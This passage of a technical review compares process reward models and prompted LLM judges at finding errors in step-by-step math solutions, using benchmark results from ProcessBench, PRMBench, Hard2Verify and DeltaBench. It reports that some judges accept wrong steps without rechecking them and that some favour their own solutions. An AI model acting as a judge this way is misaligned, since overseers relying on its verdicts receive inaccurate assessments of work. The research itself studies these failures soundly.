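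| PathFinder-PRM-7B | The same, plus filtered continuation labels | 69.5 |
| R-PRM-7B | Writes an analysis first | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | About 1.5 million automatic labels | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | Writes an analysis first | 74.3 |
| GPRM-4B | Writes an analysis and sees later steps | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | The same, with a larger model | 75.8 |

The first two rows use the same human dataset and the same 7B base model. PathFinder, the PRM by Pala and colleagues, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to judge the step. They attribute the gain to this division of the task. But the extra labels also contain information from a 32B reasoning model, so the PRM may also have benefited from a stronger judge.

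Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the Qwen team trained without human step labels, scored higher than PathFinder but used more than three times as much data. The team used consensus filtering, which keeps labels on which different sources agree. They likewise trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on a combination of continuation labels and a prompted judge's verdicts, so its score is not evidence that PRMs can do without prompted judges.

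R-PRM, GenPRM and ThinkPRM write out their reasoning about each step before labelling it. Training data for such models often comes from a prompted judge that writes many critiques, and the trainers keep those whose verdicts match human step labels. The resulting evaluator works much like a prompted judge, except that it has been fine-tuned on critiques that reached the right verdict.

For each step, GPRM reads the problem, the earlier steps with its verdicts on them, and the later steps. It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid on its own, and whether it serves the original problem. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, then used reinforcement learning on hard cases from PRM800K. The second stage raised the 4B model's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to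 74.3.

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 5.4 points over strong baselines, which is the gap between GPRM-14B and R-PRM. The gap to GenPRM, which is half the size of GPRM-14B, is only 1.5 points. A gap this small is hard to trust across papers because reported scores for the same model can differ by more. Pala and colleagues give 58.5 for the PRM800K model that scored 56.5 in the original comparison.

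The choice of base model may matter more than any of these methods. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, and it scored 83.0 despite being much smaller than GPRM-14B. That is still below the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024 with a single critique and no training for the task.

### Learning from a model's own probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) introduces uPRM, a PRM trained without step labels or an answer key. Its training signal comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to correctness marks.

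To score the claim that step j is the first error, a program inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j. The score is:

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over all steps t before j

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the plus and minus signs after each step, rescaled to add up to 1. For "no error", every step gets a plus. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The probability that step 2 is the first error is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Step 1 gets 0.1, step 3 gets 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054, and "no error" gets 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216. A judge that picks the most probable option would pick step 2.

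Gadetsky and colleagues use this simple judge as their baseline. For training, they put several marked solutions in one prompt so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the PRM to propose error positions that make the whole batch of marks probable. The model could assign a high score to a batch that marked every solution's error in the same place, so the team added a correction.

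Both evaluators used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Zheng and colleagues had already tested the same model with written critiques:

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| One written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Majority of eight critiques | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

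uPRM clearly beats the baseline that Gadetsky and colleagues call "LLM-as-a-Judge", but that baseline never writes anything. Simply asking the model to explain itself does slightly better than uPRM on average. The achievement is that uPRM comes close to a written critique without generating one, which should make it much cheaper to run on many solutions.

The team also argues that locating errors isn't the main purpose of a PRM. In one test, each PRM had to choose the best of eight solutions to each problem. Math-Shepherd's choices were right 60.4% of the time, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 60.6% and uPRM's 60.1%, although the first two PRMs are 42 points apart on ProcessBench. A PRM can apparently pick out good solutions without being able to locate the errors in bad ones, so its accuracy at choosing solutions is weak evidence of whether it can replace a human who checks steps.

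### Newer prompted judges usually notice the error

Prompted models improved as well. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested several open-weight and commercial models from 2025 on ProcessBench, taking a majority vote over eight responses. They scored each verdict on whether it named the exact step of the first error, whether it was within one step, and whether it was right about the solution containing any error. The figures below are for judges that did not see the correct answer.

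| Evaluator | Exact step | Within one step | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 84.7% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, prompted | 84.4% | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted | 83.2% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 75.8% | 83.6% | 93.3% |
| OPV-32B, trained | 80.9% | 88.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained | 76.7% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

By the end of 2025, a good prompted judge was nearly always right about whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error. Under the exact rule, gpt-oss-120b got 15.3% of solutions wrong. In about a quarter of these, it was wrong about whether there was an error. In the rest, it detected an error but named a different step from the experts, and about half the time it named the neighbouring step. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since experts also often disagreed about where the error was.

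Neither these accuracies nor the F1 scores in the same paper are comparable with the balanced F1 scores above. Wu and colleagues calculate ordinary F1 with "correct" as the positive class, which gives gpt-oss-120b 80.3. If their figures pool all 3,400 solutions, this F1 and the accuracy imply that the model accepted about 90% of correct solutions and located about 82% of errors. Its balanced F1 would then be about 86, compared with about 83 for OPV-32B and 79 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Pooling o1-mini's results in the same way gives 87. On this estimate, the best open models of 2025 had roughly caught up with o1-mini, though they used eight critiques and o1-mini used one.

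Wu and colleagues think ProcessBench has become too easy. Its solutions come from models that did not reason at length before answering, and such models tend to make elementary mistakes. All its problems also have a final answer that a program can check. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge can check the work of current models.

### Different kinds of error

ProcessBench doesn't classify its errors, so it can't be used to find which kinds an evaluator misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test this by having GPT-4o alter correct solutions from PRM800K. It has 6,216 items in nine categories. In eight of them, GPT-4o introduced a particular kind of error. The ninth contains only alternative correct solutions, so an evaluator that accepts everything does well on it.

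The evaluators mark every step. Their PRMScore is a weighted combination of the ordinary F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. Random guessing gets 50. The table compares humans with a PRM and a prompted model from the original test, and the later GPRM-14B.

| Planted fault | Humans | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
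| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| False statement made confidently | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 75.2 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

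Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and Gemini have almost the same overall score, but the PRM is better at detecting false statements that are presented with confidence or disguised by small changes, while Gemini is much better at detecting redundancy. This is probably because a redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained to predict whether steps are correct should accept it, which PRMBench counts as a mistake. The PRM's low redundancy score may therefore reflect a different definition of a good step more than a failure to understand the solution. Both evaluators did badly at detecting missing conditions, which is harder to explain this way because a missing condition can make an argument invalid.

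Many of the PRMs also accepted too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95.0% of correct steps but caught only 13.0% of wrong ones. GPT-4o's rates were 82.9% and 58.2%. Its overall score was 66.8 with two worked examples in the prompt and 68.1 with none, so Song and colleagues, who used examples, may have slightly underrated it.

The planted errors limit what the test can show. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so a small share of the labels may be wrong. GPT-4o also judged errors it had written itself, and errors that a model plants on request may differ from those that solvers make by accident.

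This last problem matters for GPRM's lead. Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on solutions with errors planted according to a list of types, similar to how Song and colleagues built PRMBench. GPRM-14B beats GenPRM by 7.2 points on PRMBench but by only 1.5 on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. This difference would be expected if GPRM had partly learned to recognise planted errors, much as ROSCOE's fine-tuned embeddings did. But GPRM can also see later steps, which could help more on PRMBench's longer solutions, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

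### How well training transfers

A fine-tuned evaluator can learn to find errors in general or learn the habits of particular annotators and solvers. Tests on its developers' own data can't easily show which it has learned.

Wu and colleagues provide one of the better comparisons. Their model, OPV-32B, checks long reasoning chains after another model has removed failed attempts and repeated calculations. They trained it from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on expert labels in several rounds. In each round, the experts mostly labelled solutions on which the current version gave inconsistent verdicts. The team held out 2,200 labelled solutions as a test set, OPV-Bench.

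| Exact-step accuracy | OPV-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before training | 61.7% | 75.8% |
| OPV-32B, after training | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, prompted | 61.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 57.9% | 84.7% |

Training raised accuracy by 10.2 points on OPV-Bench, the team's own test, and by about half as much (5.1 points) on ProcessBench, whose solutions and labels came from another team. The trained model scored 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on OPV-Bench but almost four points lower on ProcessBench.

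The reversal has two plausible explanations. OPV-Bench is harder and contains more subtle errors, so expert training may help most where general ability is not enough. Alternatively, OPV may have learned where these particular annotators place an error. OPV also leads in detecting whether a solution contains any error, by 83.1% to 75.6% for gpt-oss-120b. This gives some support to the first explanation, because learning a convention about an error's location wouldn't help much in deciding whether a solution is sound. The annotators' standards for what counts as an error could still contribute to OPV's lead. Relabelling some of OPV-Bench with experts from outside the project would help distinguish between the two explanations.

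Moving to another subject is harder still. *LSR-Ben* tested 13 PRMs and 11 prompted models on science and logic, and all but two of the PRMs were trained only on mathematics. The existing PRMs failed to generalise, even though the researchers used 40 labelled solutions from each subdomain to choose new thresholds for the PRMs that needed them. Prompted models also did worse than in mathematics but could still find some errors. PRMs tended to overlook errors, while prompted models tended to report too many.

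But training in mathematics can help in other domains. Without further training, GPRM-14B located the earliest mistake in 54.0% of the records in Agent Error Bench, a collection of failed attempts by AI agents at household, shopping and research tasks. GPT-4.1 located it in 28.0% when prompted directly and 45.0% with a debugging procedure. This is a good result for a 14B model, but GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so the result does not show how GPRM-14B compares with the best prompted judges of late 2026.

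## Harder problems and longer reasoning: judges that accept wrong steps

ProcessBench was fairly easy for good judges within a year of its release. Two harder tests came out in 2025. Hard2Verify contains solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, and DeltaBench contains the long reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer, including false starts and revisions. Most judges did badly on both, on Hard2Verify mainly because they accepted steps that experts had marked as wrong.

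### Results on Hard2Verify

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted judges and six PRMs on the 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompted judges saw the problem and the numbered steps, but no reference solution. They did the step-label task and the first-error task in separate runs. The reasoning models used their highest thinking setting.

| Judge | Step labels: balanced F1 | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | First error: balanced F1 |
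|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.7 | 94.8% | 67.3% | 60.0 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 97.0% | 36.5% | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 21.3 |
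| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

Some of these judges had scored much higher on ProcessBench. In the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama located the first error in only two of the 158 flawed solutions.

The experiment can't separate the causes of this drop, because Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in several ways. The problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators were stricter about missing justification. Most of the problems also have no short answer, so a judge can't work out the answer itself and compare. The solutions are also longer, averaging about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 760 for the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

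The first-error scores are also imprecise. With only 42 of the 200 solutions entirely correct, a single solution changes a judge's acceptance rate by 2.4 points. The PRM scores are even less precise, because they appear to come from only half the solutions. Pandit and colleagues used 100 solutions to choose the PRMs' thresholds, and the rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B match whole-number counts for the other 100, of which only 18 were correct.

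### Weak judges accept almost everything

All 23 prompted judges accepted at least 84% of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they caught ranged from 10% to 79%. The weaker the judge, the fewer wrong steps it caught and the more correct steps it accepted.

Approval from a very lenient judge is weak evidence that a step is correct. In Hard2Verify, 58% of all steps are correct, compared with about 61% of the steps that GPT-4.1 accepted and about 86% of those that GPT-5 accepted.

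Pandit and colleagues read some of the verdicts from Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, and found that it often accepted claims that the solution had only partly justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for a single input and then treated them as equal in general. The annotators objected that equality for one input does not make the coefficients match. For example, x² and 2x are equal when x is 2, but they are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this error.

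In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as an odd integer plus a fraction between 2/3 and 1. That leaves out numbers such as 2.1, an even integer plus a small fraction. The annotators noticed the missing case, but Seed-OSS-36B again accepted the step.

Judges may find omissions especially hard to notice. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which three small judges had to decide whether the answers in worked solutions followed. Some solutions were intact, some had a required step deleted, and some had a plausible invented fact added. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. It flagged 2.0% of the intact solutions, so it barely distinguished these from the solutions with a missing step.

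That result is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems. The judges were asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. Hard2Verify has a similar ambiguity. Its judges were told to check that each step is correct and logically consistent with what came before, but its annotators were also told to require that a solution establish every result it uses. A judge could follow its prompt and still accept an under-justified step that the annotators had to reject.

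### Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the judges roughly follows their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems. They suggest that a judge may need some minimum level of solving ability. This is plausible, since someone who could not have found a case in a proof will probably not notice when it is missing.

But longer reasoning could also explain the ordering. Models that reason at length before answering tend to be better at both solving and judging, and several of the weakest judges, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, do not reason this way. Checking at length could help a model judge steps even in problems it cannot solve. Comparing each judge's accuracy on problems it can and cannot solve would help settle the question.

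Leniency can also come from failing to check a step, not only from a lack of mathematical ability. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when the small model Qwen3-8B accepted a wrong step in ProcessBench, it often repeated the step instead of recalculating it. In a problem about counting bandages, one solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B restated the story and accepted the result.

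The team suspected that the model was inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote anything about it. To test this, they collected flawed solutions that the model sometimes accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. They recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They then subtracted the average for false acceptances from the average for correct rejections to get a direction they could add to the model's activity later, without fine-tuning. With this change, the same model worked out that −16 + 100 is 84 and rejected the bandage step.

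So Qwen3-8B could do the arithmetic but hadn't done it. But applying the change to every solution made the judge reject more correct ones. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and used its predictions to push the judge towards strictness or leniency. This improved the balanced F1 on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. The method goes beyond prompting, since it requires access to the model's internals and about 11,000 labelled examples.

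### How low is a guess?

Pandit and colleagues' guessing level of 50% makes the first-error results look worse than they are. Of the 29 judges, 21 score below 50, but only three (Llama-3.3-70B and the two Skywork PRMs) score below 12.5, the more realistic guessing level for nine-step solutions. Another four prompted judges score between 15 and 19, not much better than guessing, while Seed-OSS-36B scores well above guessing at 45.2.

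Even in the step-label task, a judge with a balanced F1 below 50 can be better than a coin toss. GPT-4.1 scores only 24.7 because it rarely rejects any step, but it rejects 14.1% of wrong steps and only 1.8% of correct ones, so a rejection is quite good evidence that the step is wrong.

### Naming the first error or labelling every step

To find the first error, a researcher can ask the judge where it is, or ask the judge to label every step and take the first one it marks as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with all 23 prompted judges. Labelling every step raised the balanced F1 of 12 judges and lowered that of 11.

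They suggest that labelling makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps strong judges find errors. The underlying rates, calculated from their results, only partly support this. Each cell below gives the figure for naming the step, then the figure for labelling every step.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 78.6% → 85.7% | 62.7% → 67.7% |
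| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 52.4% → 81.0% | 52.5% → 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 52.4% → 90.5% | 39.9% → 42.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 88.1% → 97.6% | 30.4% → 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 → 11.9 | 92.9% → 97.6% | 12.0% → 6.3% |

Gemini's score rose when it labelled every step because it rejected fewer correct solutions. It did not locate more errors. Of the 23 judges, 19 accepted more correct solutions when they labelled every step, while only 10 located more errors.

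Labelling every step therefore seems mainly to make judges more lenient, perhaps because a request to identify "the first incorrect step" suggests that there is one. Greater leniency helps a judge that raises many false alarms, as Gemini did, but hurts one that already accepts nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues sensibly recommend trying both formats with each judge, but the comparison requires some labelled solutions.

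### Newer judges and a more demanding prompt

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify's step labels with a more demanding prompt. The judge had to quote the faulty passage, explain the mistake, rate each criticism from 1 to 5 for how specific it was, and drop any rated below 4.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 85.0% | 82.8% |
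| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 89.9% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 89.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 90.3% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 65.4 | 93.5% | 50.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.8 | 96.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.3 | 97.9% | 34.7% |

GPT-5.4 is the only one of these judges that isn't clearly lenient. The others missed between 37% and 65% of the wrong steps.

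Wang and colleagues' prompt probably made some of the models more lenient. With the original prompt, gpt-oss-120B had scored 74.6 and caught 61.7% of wrong steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 83.1 that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached with the original prompt, and the newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at mathematics. A rule that discards vague criticism would also discard a justified suspicion that the judge can't yet state precisely. Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts only for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original and 83.9 with theirs. The results for the other models may therefore understate what they can do.

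With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 did in 2025. Newer models may have stopped improving at this task, or the remaining disagreements may come from errors in the labels and from conventions that a judge can't infer, such as marking a proof's last step as incorrect when a case is missing. Experts could find out which explanation is right by reviewing the disagreements without seeing the original labels.

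### Thinking longer or asking more often

With more computing power, users can let a judge think longer or ask it several times. Pandit and colleagues found that longer thinking helped a lot. Between the lowest and highest thinking settings, the balanced F1 for step labels rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12%, from roughly 76 to 86.

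They also collected 32 quick judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B and took a majority vote on each step among random samples of 4 to 16 judgments. The votes were hardly better than a single quick judgment. Their explanation is that checking a proof is sequential, so several quick judgments can't replace a careful one.

The voting rule may also explain why judges accept wrong steps. Suppose a judge notices a certain error in 40% of its attempts. A majority vote among three attempts catches the error only 35% of the time, because most attempts miss it. If one objection out of three is enough to reject a step, the judge catches the error 78% of the time. But this rule also raises more false alarms. A correct step that the judge rejects in 5% of attempts would be rejected 14% of the time.

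Wang and colleagues' results with three runs of gpt-oss-120B fit this explanation:

| How the verdicts were combined | Balanced F1 | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (average of three) | 68.2 | 93.3% | 53.7% |
| Majority vote | 67.4 | 94.4% | 52.4% |
| One objection is enough | 80.2 | 87.3% | 74.1% |
| Discussion between the runs | 82.3 | 86.4% | 78.6% |

During the discussion, another copy of the model, which did not see the problem or the solution, chose who spoke next and wrote up the agreed errors. Discussion gained only two points over accepting every objection. It did slightly worse in two of the six panels that Wang and colleagues tried.

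These runs used a high thinking setting, so they don't prove that the one-objection rule would improve quick judgments. But they show that the failure of majority voting is weak evidence against asking a model several times. The gain also costs little when the model is cheap. The three-run discussion cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, while a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7, cost $79.13. Giving Opus three runs as well would have made the comparison fairer.

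However, repeated runs share many of their mistakes. In this case, 26% of the wrong steps went undetected in all three runs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the runs' misses had been unrelated.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the one-objection rule with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. The rule caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but raised more false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, they had the model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. This method caught about as many errors and raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

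One of their examples shows why separate modules can help. A proof established that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative. Much later, it treated this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The judge detected the mismatch when the earlier result was written out next to the argument that relied on it.

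Research mathematics is harder still. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing errors that the mathematicians later corrected. Even with eight runs, both the ordinary judge and the modular method missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On 16 proofs with detailed referee reports, a single run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors with a direct prompt and 66% with the modular method. Further runs of the direct prompt found almost no new errors in these proofs, so repeating a run seems to help less when the judge lacks the ability to recognize the error.

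### Judging its own solutions

The three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions also served as judges, so Pandit and colleagues could check how each one judged its own steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost all correct steps, regardless of which model wrote them.

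Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions too, so the reason may be that Gemini's errors are harder to notice, rather than that models overlook their own mistakes. All three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions.

The catch rate therefore depends on both the judge and the source of the solutions. To isolate the effect of self-judging, a researcher would have to test whether Gemini trails GPT-5 by more on Gemini's own solutions than on solutions from other sources.

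### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each of the three models solved a problem with how well it checked its own solution. For each problem, they calculated the share of the model's steps that were correct and the share that the model later labelled the same way as the annotators. The share labelled the same way was almost always higher. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, and that judges may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

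Comparing a judge's agreement with annotators to the solving model's step accuracy favors the judge. Suppose a solution has ten steps and six are correct, so the model scores 60%. A judge that accepts every step without reading it agrees with the annotators on those six and also scores 60%. If the judge catches just one of the four wrong steps and rejects no correct ones, it scores 70%, which makes checking appear easier than solving.

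In general, if c is the share of correct steps, the judge's score is:

c × TPR + (1 − c) × TNR

A judge's agreement with the annotators is higher than c, the share of steps that are correct, whenever the judge catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. GPT-4.1 passes this test on Hard2Verify even though it missed 86% of the wrong steps. Its labels match the annotators' on 63% of steps, while the solvers got 58% right. GPT-4.1 didn't write these solutions, but a model that judged its own work this badly would also pass the test.

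The three models' labels contained some useful information about their own solutions, but this finding doesn't show that a model can reliably check work it couldn't have produced.

### Long reasoning with false starts

The solutions in Hard2Verify are polished proofs. Reasoning models also produce much longer working, in which they try an idea, doubt it, go back and try something else. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench to test judges on this kind of text. (This is not the team behind SocREval.)

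DeltaBench has 1,236 reasoning chains by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. The team mostly chose chains whose final answers had failed automatic checks. Labelling every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into about 16 sections per chain, each covering one subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether it changed strategy or reconsidered earlier work. They judged 27% of the sections redundant, and about two thirds of the attempts to reconsider earlier work achieved nothing.

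The judges had to list all the sections with errors. The team calculated an ordinary F1 for wrong sections in each chain and averaged the results. The table adds the results that Wang and colleagues obtained in 2026 with their own prompt:

| Judge | Wrong sections found | Flagged sections that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
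| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 65.6% | 42.9% | 47.2 |

o1-mini's result is the most surprising, because it had easily beaten every other judge in the original ProcessBench comparison. Some reasoning models did poorly partly because they didn't follow instructions. Some tried to solve the problem instead of reviewing the solution, and o1-preview often assumed the solution was correct without checking it properly.

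Prompted judges also did worse as the chains got longer, while the PRMs, which score one section at a time, stayed fairly steady. Judges were usually best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting a bad choice of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 for calculation errors and 23 for strategy errors.

The ranking of PRMs depends heavily on the score cutoff for flagging errors. He et al. flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. When they used a fixed cutoff based on the lowest 5% of scores, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above every prompted judge they had tested. They consider this an overestimate because the cutoff forces the PRM to flag a fixed proportion. Still, since changing the cutoff moves the PRM from clearly below GPT-4 Turbo to clearly above it, the lower score doesn't show that the PRM is worse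 at recognising errors.

Even GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4 Turbo by only about six points, which seems small for a much newer model. The scoring may explain part of this. According to Wang and colleagues, DeltaBench's scoring program counts a section as wrong if the annotators marked it as an error or as not useful. A judge that correctly accepts a true but pointless section therefore loses credit as if it had missed an error. Until someone publishes separate scores for errors and useless sections, readers can't tell from DeltaBench whether a judge is lenient or was only looking for mistakes.

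He et al. also found that the three models that wrote the chains were worse at judging their own chains than one another's. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own chains. As with Gemini on Hard2Verify, some of this gap could arise because some models' errors are easier to notice than others'.

Wang and colleagues tested judges on long reasoning chains without using human labels. Nemotron 3 Super generated 1,920 solutions to 30 competition problems, averaging 13,000 tokens each, and a panel of judges looked for errors. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer and 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. Nemotron then retried every flagged problem. It got 71.2% right when given only the numbers of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. The panel's explanations were therefore useful on the whole, but the test didn't measure how many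 of them a human expert would accept.

### Errors that a chain corrects

Labelling rules for short solutions don't say clearly what to do when a chain notices its own mistake. The earlier example from the Hard2Verify instructions can be extended to show the problem:

1. 1 + 1 = 3.
2. Adding 5 gives 8.
3. Wait, 1 + 1 is 2, so the total is 7.
4. The answer is 7.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such chains. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect, so step 2 is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is correct, so steps 3 and 4 are correct. The rule used for the Lean labels marks everything after the first failure as incorrect, so it would reject all four steps.

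To find out whether existing PRMs could handle corrected errors, the team collected solutions with right final answers. Some contained no errors, and others contained errors that the solver later fixed. The PRMs had to decide whether each solution was correct:

| PRM | No errors | Errors corrected later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

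These figures measure how often the PRM accepted the solution, so rejecting a chain because of an error that the solver fixed counts as a mistake. In the first-error task, the correct answer for the four-step chain above is step 1. Math-Shepherd's low score may come partly from detecting real errors, which would count in its favor in ProcessBench.

The team also trained its own PRM on labels from a prompted judge that used the two new rules. On a separate set of chains, 85% of the steps it accepted were correct, and it accepted 81% of the correct steps. A PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct. The new PRM had an advantage because its training labels followed the same rules as the test labels. The test labels also came partly from o1, so the comparison measures agreement with those rules more than agreement with human experts.

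## Grading proofs with and without a reference solution

Competition juries usually grade a proof from 0 to 7 instead of labelling its steps. Two proofs that each contain one error can get grades of 6 and 0, depending on how much of the argument still holds, so a judge that finds every error can still give the wrong grade.

### From errors to a grade

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme for it, simplified here:

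- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case.
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials must lack the same power of x.
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero.
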